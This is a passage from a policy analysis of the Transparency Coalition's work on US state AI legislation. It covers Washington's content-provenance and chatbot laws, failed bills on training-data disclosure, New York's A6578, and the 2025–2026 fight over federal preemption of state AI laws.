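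At the House hearing on 14 January 2026, Jaisimha again spoke for the Coalition. Consumer Reports (2026) wrote in support, arguing that a bill so similar to California's would create no new obligations for companies that operate nationally. Opponents answered that California was already reconsidering its law, and SB 1000 showed that it was. Amy Harris of the Washington Technology Industry Association (WTIA) was the only person to testify before the Appropriations Committee, and she opposed the bill. She appreciated some of the changes but thought the new definitions were ambiguous, according to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report E2SHB 1170* (2026). The House passed the bill on 13 February by 56 votes to 37.

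Jaisimha and his colleague Steve Wimmer testified before the Senate's environment, energy and technology committee on 20 February. Harris again opposed the bill. Four days later the committee removed the detection tool and the latent disclosure, and required provenance data only "to the extent commercially and technically reasonable". On 27 February Harris and TechNet's lobbyist testified for the bill at the Ways and Means Committee. The Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report E2SHB 1170* (2026) lists no Coalition witness at that hearing. Washington Retail's *AI bills signed into law as Olympia’s focus on artificial intelligence grows* (2026) says that the group, which lobbies for shop owners, also changed its position, from opposing the bill to neutral.

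The Senate passed the amended bill 46 to 3, the House agreed 55 to 38, and Governor Bob Ferguson signed it on 24 March 2026. The table compares the House's version with the session law (Washington State Legislature, *Engrossed Second Substitute House Bill 1170*, 2026) and California's current rules.

| | HB 1170 as the House passed it | HB 1170 as signed | California since SB 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
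| Who must comply | Developers above a computing threshold with revenue over $500 million | Producers of systems with over 1 million monthly users, open to consumers in the state | Producers of any generative AI system publicly accessible in the state |
| Hidden information | Company, system, version, date and time, identifier | Enough for a user to assess whether the company's AI made or materially altered the file | The same items as the House version, plus whether the AI created or altered the file |
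| Visible label | Users must have the option | Not required | Not required |
| Free checking tool | Required | Not required | Required; another company's tool will do |
| Resistance to removal | Difficult to remove, or recoverable, where feasible | "Commercially and technically reasonable methods" | Permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general, city attorneys, county counsel |
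| Start | 1 January 2028 | 1 February 2027 | 2 August 2026; new terms from 30 September 2026 |

The signed law still requires hidden information in the file but no longer specifies most of what it must contain. A company that uses a common technical standard automatically meets the duty to make the data hard to remove. The law names the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose leaders include Adobe, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. The WTIA's change of position makes sense because the companies' own standard now satisfies part of the law.

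The threshold is also less clear than legislators seem to have intended. Senate staff described it as a million monthly users within Washington, and Shavers had told the Task Force something similar. But the session law sets it at a million monthly users for a system accessible in the state, so a court could count users anywhere. The law excludes sales to businesses, as TechNet wanted for California. It also requires state agencies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system.

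The attorney general's office had warned the Ways and Means Committee that, without private lawsuits, enforcement would cost the office more unless legislators restored its investigative tools and its ability to recover costs. The final text puts enforcement under the state's Consumer Protection Act and omits the $100,000 cap per company in the committee's version.

Washingtonians will probably benefit more from California's law than from their own. Large companies have little reason to build a separate product for one state, and people in Washington can use the free tools that companies offer to comply with California's law. HB 1170 does give Washington's attorney general a law to enforce if a company stops marking its files.

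### The free-speech objection

John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech organisation, testified against HB 1170 in January 2025, January 2026 and February 2026. The legislature's summaries don't attribute arguments to individual speakers, but Coleman presumably made the constitutional ones.

Opponents of HB 1170 invoke the First Amendment right not to speak. They argued in the Senate that a nutrition label describes what a manufacturer sells, whereas the bill would embed the government's message in what a user says. They also warned in 2025 that the marks might encourage bias against speech made with AI. Supporters replied that the bill restricted no content and required only a truthful disclosure, and that bad actors shouldn't be able to hide behind an algorithm's anonymity.

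The objection is right that HB 1170 differs from AB 2013, which makes a company describe its own product. If a cartoonist uses an image generator to mock the governor, the cartoon is her speech, and under HB 1170 she can't decline the mark. But the mark shows only that a certain company's AI made the file, and most people who see the cartoon will never read it. Under the session law, companies also don't have to include information identifying anyone, which protects anonymous critics. The objection was stronger against SB 942's visible labels, though even those were optional for the user. How courts treat it may depend partly on the Ninth Circuit's ruling on compelled disclosure in xAI's lawsuit.

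### Two failed training data bills

HB 1168, Shavers's version of AB 2013, had its first hearing on the same day as HB 1170, and Jaisimha testified for it too. The amended bill kept ten of AB 2013's twelve topics. It dropped the dates of collection and, more importantly, whether the data included copyrighted work, according to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report HB 1168* (2025). Authors would therefore have learned even less from these disclosures than from California's.

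HB 1168 had much stronger enforcement than AB 2013, though. It named the attorney general as enforcer and set a penalty of $5,000 a day if a developer didn't correct a violation within 45 days. A year of penalties would have come to about $1.8 million. Google could easily afford that, but AB 2013 has no such penalty.

Business groups, including the WTIA and TechNet, opposed letting individuals sue. They also said that the legislature should wait for the AI Task Force and that interested parties had not had enough time to study the draft. Supporters dismissed the trade secret objection as a fear of liability, arguing that many models use the same datasets and differ because of the ingenuity that goes into building them. Robert Singleton of Chamber of Progress, which had opposed AB 2013 outright, took neither side in Olympia. Like Eleveld, he compared training data disclosure to a nutrition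 label, but he wanted amendments to discourage spurious lawsuits.

The policy committee approved HB 1168 by 8 votes to 5, and Jaisimha testified again before the Appropriations Committee on 25 February 2025. That committee let the deadline pass three days later without voting. The Transparency Coalition's *Tech lobby and a tight budget end bid for Washington State AI* (2025) attributes the bill's failure partly to the state budget. The attorney general's office had estimated that enforcement would cost $1.6 million in 2025–27, $1 million in the next two years and $0.5 million in the two after that, while the state faced a shortfall of $10 billion to $15 billion. The Coalition also blames lobbying by Microsoft, Amazon and national technology groups, and says a few key Democrats on the committee shied away from supporting the bill.

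The budget explanation is credible, because even a cheap bill is easy to drop in such a year. The lobbying explanation is plausible but harder to verify. Neither Microsoft nor Amazon appears among the witnesses at the January hearing, where trade associations argued for the industry, and the Coalition doesn't describe what the companies did. But cost can't be the only reason. LegiPlex's *Washington House Bill HB1170* (2025) shows that HB 1170 went straight from the policy committee to the House Rules Committee that year, and it also failed.

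The opponents lost one of their arguments in December 2025, when the Washington State AI Task Force's *Artificial Intelligence Task Force Interim Report* (2025) recommended that the state require developers to publish the provenance, quality, quantity and diversity of their training datasets. It also recommended that developers explain how they process the data to reduce errors and bias. Shavers tried again in January 2026 with HB 2503, which would have required disclosures from 1 January 2027. The bill restored the question about copyrighted work, according to a summary by BillTrack50 (2026).

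Jon Pincus, who runs a privacy newsletter, testified in favour of HB 2503. In *HB 2503 (AI Training data)*, he pointed out that nobody had a complete list of the models trained on LAION-5B, the image collection with the suspected child abuse material. The policy committee approved the bill on 28 January. Two days later it went to Appropriations, and FastDemocracy's *HB 2503* (2026) shows no further action there.

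The contrast with HB 1170 suggests why training data disclosure is harder to legislate than content marking. Legislators could satisfy the technology industry on marking by accepting a standard that its largest companies had already designed. A useful training data law has no similar compromise, because the details that authors and regulators most want could also help someone sue the companies.

The legislature's reports on HB 1168 and HB 1170 don't list Eleveld as a witness. Jaisimha did most of the Coalition's public work on the bills in Olympia, with help from Wimmer in 2026. Eleveld has testified in Sacramento on a bill about deepfakes. According to the Transparency Coalition's *Big Tuesday in Sacramento*, he told legislators that fake nude images were scarring girls in high schools across the country and that victims had no legal recourse.

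### Companion chatbots, HB 2225

The Coalition's other priority in Washington in 2026 was HB 2225, on companion chatbots. Ferguson had requested the bill himself, as LexBlog notes, which gave it an advantage over Shavers's bills. He signed it on the same day as HB 1170, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

In *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), the Washington State Legislature finds that long, emotionally adaptive conversations can make minors dependent on a chatbot, expose them to sexual material or reinforce thoughts of suicide. According to Mayer Brown (2026), operators must tell every user that the chatbot is artificial and not human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. The law also restricts how companion chatbots behave, and lawyers writing for Mondaq rate its protections as stronger than those in California, New York and Oregon. They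 warn operators that borderline techniques become riskier when a chatbot repeats them over a long conversation.

Unlike HB 1170, the chatbot law has a private right of action, so an injured user can sue for an injunction, actual damages and legal fees. A judge may increase the damages up to threefold, subject to a $25,000 cap. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the private right of action worried people who follow state legislation. It also expects the broad definitions in the new chatbot laws to conflict with ordinary business uses of similar technology. Washington's law sets no fixed sum for a violation, however, so a family that sues for damages will have to prove its losses.

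## Lobbying across the states and the fight over federal preemption

The Coalition has lobbied hardest in California and Washington, but it also follows AI bills across the country and has backed many in other states. This work depends on states being free to regulate AI. Since 2025, the Trump administration and some members of Congress have tried to limit that freedom through federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

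### Tracking bills and advising legislators

During legislative sessions, the Coalition publishes an update on state AI bills every Friday. It also writes guides to particular bills. The Transparency Coalition's *in the news* lists several from spring 2025, including a plain-language FAQ on a New Mexico bill, a guide to a Texas bill and a tracker for liability bills in ten states. The Coalition promises to reply within 24 hours to policymakers who ask for help through a form on its website.

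A legislator whose only aide manages her diary gets a free summary of what other states are doing, which is Eleveld's market theory in practice. In October 2025 the Transparency Coalition (2025) announced a report on the year's legislation. It had tracked nearly 600 AI bills in 45 states, and 73 of those bills had become law in 27 states. Its updates continued into 2026, and AI Law Wiki's *News April 21 2026* (2026) cites one from 24 April on a Connecticut bill.

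The summaries aren't always reliable. The Transparency Coalition's *As New York legislature adjourns, the RAISE Act awaits Gov. Hochul's signature* (2025) correctly reports that the RAISE Act, Senate bill S6953A, had passed, but later lists the same bill, as S6953, among those that had failed, apparently by mistake.

The Coalition also tries to get specific provisions into bills. One is the Training Data Verification Request, which would let people ask a developer whether it had trained a model on a particular work. In February 2025 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the California Assembly's privacy committee, included such a provision in AB 412, a bill on copyrighted training data. According to the Coalition's *Legislative update* (2025), Jaisimha said it had advocated these requests since AB 2013 passed. He testified for AB 412 in March, and the committee approved it. The timing suggests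 some influence, though Bauer-Kahan could have got the idea elsewhere.

AB 2013 doesn't require this yes-or-no answer. The Coalition also wanted Bauer-Kahan to add a right to have work deleted. That right is much harder to honour, because removing a drawing from a dataset doesn't remove what a trained model has already learned from it.

AB 412 was one of eleven bills in six states that the Coalition was backing that February. Wimmer went to Santa Fe to testify for New Mexico's bill on AI discrimination. A committee approved it 5 to 1, but the House never voted on it. Virginia's governor vetoed a bill on high-risk AI. In Texas, Giovanni Capriglione rewrote his AI bill, TRAIGA, and dropped most of the duties it would have placed on private companies. When Governor Greg Abbott signed it in June, the Coalition still celebrated it as the first comprehensive AI law in a red state.

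### The move towards children and chatbots

The Transparency Coalition's *AI Transparency For the Greater Good*, written in late 2024, lists four priorities for policymakers, with no mention of children or chatbots: marking AI-made content, publishing "ingredients lists" for training data, requiring opt-in consent for personal data, and limiting how much personal data companies collect.

By February 2025, four of the Coalition's eleven bills were about children. Nebraska senators had introduced all four at the request of the Republican governor, Jim Pillen. Only one dealt mainly with AI; it would add computer-generated images to the state's child pornography laws. Another would require school boards to restrict phones.

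The Transparency Coalition then turned to chatbots. Of 25 posts on its Bluesky account between 20 June and 17 November 2025, seven were about harm from chatbots and only one mentioned training data. The account publicised research on companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend or partner. It also covered a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after conversations with ChatGPT. In 2026 the Coalition made Washington state's chatbot law one of its priorities there.

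The Coalition was partly following the interests of state legislators. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counts 98 chatbot bills in 34 states. Children's safety also appeals to both parties, and it already concerned Eleveld, who had always cited social media when arguing for early regulation.

But chatbot laws rest on a different theory from the one Eleveld started with. They require warnings, age checks and limits on what a product may say to a child, and a state can enforce these without knowing what the model was trained on. This approach is closer to ITIF's advice to regulate outputs. The Coalition hasn't abandoned training data, as its support for California in the xAI case shows, but it has found chatbots easier to legislate on.

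### New York's training data bill

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly from Manhattan, introduced A6578, the Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency Act, in March 2025. The Assembly passed it that June, but it died in the Senate. According to PRIA's *Establishes the artificial intelligence training data transparency act*, the bill was amended twice in early 2026 before the Assembly passed it again on 5 May. The Senate passed it on 4 June, according to FastDemocracy.

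The New York State Assembly's original bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency Act* (2025), went further than California's law in one respect, by including a section on employees. For example, a bank that built a generative AI assistant largely from its staff's emails would have had to tell each of those employees what the assistant was for and whether the data included personal information, even if the bank never released the assistant to the public. The Assembly's January 2026 version kept the section and moved the bill's start from 2026 to 2027. The February version removed the section.

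The remaining text is close to a copy of AB 2013. The New York State Assembly's final version covers the same twelve topics and reaches back to the same date. The two lists of topics don't support the claim in MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* that New York's bill requires more detail than California's. New York's bill is slightly broader, though, because it doesn't exempt security systems. Like AB 2013, it contains no penalty and names no enforcer, so the attorney general would probably have to rely on general powers against unlawful business conduct.

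The Coalition's documented role in A6578 is small. In April 2025, a Transparency Coalition update summarised the bill in a list of those the group was supporting or following. The update gave more prominence to Bores's Stop Deepfakes Act, a content-marking bill it called one of the Coalition's top priorities in New York. It mentions no drafting or testimony on A6578, and the June recap of the New York session omits the bill, although the Assembly had passed it nine days earlier. Bores's own choice seems to be the main reason New York followed California.

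In mid-November 2026, the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A6578B* (2025) still showed the bill as passed by both chambers, with no decision from Governor Kathy Hochul. She has until the end of the year to decide and can negotiate changes to the text as a condition of signing.

Hochul's other decisions on AI bills have been mixed. In October she signed a law on children's use of chatbots that covers twelve categories of unsafe features, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. On 20 November she vetoed a bill that would have made generative AI systems warn users that their answers might be wrong. Trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against it. Hochul objected that the bill covered artistic content as well as factual answers and might violate free speech, according to *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy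 warnings* (Campbell, 2026). A6578 is less exposed to that objection because it requires documentation on a developer's website, not warnings alongside AI output. But xAI is making a related argument against the California law that A6578 copies.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill, with a clause that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. The clause also covered "automated decision systems", a term broad enough to include much ordinary software. The Senate's version would instead have denied certain federal broadband funds to states that continued to enforce such laws.

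On 26 June, the Transparency Coalition (2025) published a statement calling the moratorium a "10-year gag order". The phrase is misleading because legislators could still have debated and passed AI laws, though states couldn't have enforced most of them. The statement also lists many state laws as at risk, including laws against AI-made child abuse material. This is overstated too, since the House version exempted provisions with criminal penalties, which many of those laws carry.

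The Coalition's main arguments are better. It calls the states "laboratories of democracy", where legislators can test rules before the whole country adopts them. AI suits this approach because nobody yet knows which rules work. California, for example, replaced much of its content-marking law within two months of its start date, and other states could learn from that.

The Coalition also argued in the statement that the moratorium would hurt American companies by weakening consumers' fragile trust in AI. This is plausible but hard to prove, and the Coalition offered no evidence that people use AI more where states regulate it. The statement is unsigned, so Eleveld may not have written it. He made a similar point about business in an interview with Westmont that November, saying that consumer protection "creates space for ethical companies to thrive".

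The Coalition's most important argument is that Congress should not remove the states' AI rules without replacing them. It accepts that federal law will displace state law once Congress passes AI rules of its own. The distinction is sensible, but displacement isn't as automatic as the Coalition implies. Congress can also set a minimum and let states go further, as it did with health privacy.

On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause, adopting an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington. The Coalition was a small part of a very large opposition. Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* notes that state attorneys general, legislators and 17 Republican governors had publicly opposed the moratorium.

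### Preemption after the Senate vote

Republican leaders tried again to preempt state AI laws in late 2025, through the annual defence bill, and failed. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. It directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify the laws it considered onerous. It also threatened to withhold some of the states' federal broadband money.

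The order required the Commerce Department to look for state laws that might unconstitutionally compel AI companies to disclose information, as xAI claims AB 2013 does. It also told officials to draft a federal preemption law that would leave state child safety laws alone. The Coalition's newer child safety agenda was therefore much less at risk than its original transparency agenda.

The order couldn't repeal any state law by itself. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has contested every federal preemption move since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws. It is right about the president. An agency can sometimes override state law, but only with authority from Congress.

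In February 2026 the White House opposed a bill in Utah, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). The Coalition had applauded the AI work of the Republican legislator behind the bill, Doug Fiefia, the previous summer. In March the White House published recommendations asking Congress to prevent states from regulating the development of AI.

The Commerce Department missed its deadlines. MultiState's *Weekly Updates*, in an entry from about September 2026, calls the federal threats ineffective and says that no lawsuits had followed, but it also attributes a slowdown in state regulation in early 2026 partly to federal pressure. A threat can work without a lawsuit if it persuades a legislator to drop a bill, and there is no reliable way to count bills dropped for that reason.

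MultiState notes that Leading the Future, a pro-industry political action committee, raised more than $100 million but failed to defeat candidates who favoured regulation.

The most developed proposal in Congress was a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it on 4 June 2026 (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the preemption as covering laws on AI development. In return, the draft would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer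 advocates also objected.

The draft is harder for the Coalition to dismiss than the 2025 moratorium because it would replace state rules with federal ones. But auditing four large developers would not replace the public descriptions of training data that AB 2013 requires from them and from thousands of smaller companies. A law about training data is also clearly a law about AI development, whereas a chatbot law mostly concerns how people use the finished product.

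Congress had not broadly preempted state AI laws by early December 2026. The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections makes a sweeping moratorium less likely, though it may improve the chances of a compromise. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard is possible.

### How bad is the patchwork?

The US Chamber of Commerce argues that more than 1,000 state AI bills are creating a costly patchwork of rules. This is a real problem, especially for small companies. Google can pay lawyers to read every state's definition of "developer", while a ten-person start-up may have to choose between that and hiring an engineer.

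In a January 2026 letter, a coalition asked for temporary preemption, which is easier to defend than a ten-year ban. A short pause would save companies from designing products around state rules that Congress might soon replace, and states would recover their powers if Congress did nothing. But a pause would also remove much of the pressure on Congress to act. Three years is also a long time in AI, and the Transparency Coalition did not exist three years before the Obernolte–Trahan draft.

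The figure of 1,000 bills exaggerates the burden, because companies only have to obey the bills that become law. By the Coalition's count, only about one in eight of the bills it tracked in 2025 had become law by late October. Many of these laws were narrow, such as one against AI posing as a nurse. Still, 73 new laws in ten months is a lot for companies to review, and they also spend money tracking bills that fail.

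The Coalition implies that states can make their AI laws consistent by copying one another. In February 2025 it said that passing Washington's versions of the two California laws would help establish "a consistent industry standard for all AI developers". If every state used California's text, a company could meet all the states' requirements by complying with one set of rules.

For training data, this has partly worked. New York kept all twelve of California's topics, and Washington's HB 1168 would have kept ten. A developer could have satisfied all three by writing one document on all twelve topics and posting it before the earliest deadline. But each state defines personal information through its own statutes, so a dataset might contain it under one state's law but not another's. A cautious company could use the broadest definition.

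State rules on content marking are less consistent. Washington started from California's text but ended with different thresholds and no requirement for a detection tool, while California rewrote the original. More versions are coming. By March 2026, Utah's legislature had passed a bill on provenance data and Arizona's Senate had passed another, according to Troutman Pepper Locke. A company can usually comply everywhere by meeting the strictest rule, but it has to keep checking which rule that is. Common technical standards such as C2PA's will probably improve consistency more than copying the wording of bills, because legislators can amend a bill without changing the file format.

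The Coalition's answer is hardest to defend for chatbots. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Fryc, 2026) describes "a complex and increasingly fragmented compliance landscape". Companies can't comply with chatbot laws just by publishing a longer document. New York's law requires several ways of checking a user's age, including at least one that doesn't depend on a government ID. Another state could require different checks or ban different features, which would force companies to change the product itself. The case for a single national rule is therefore strongest for chatbots, which the Coalition moved into from training data.
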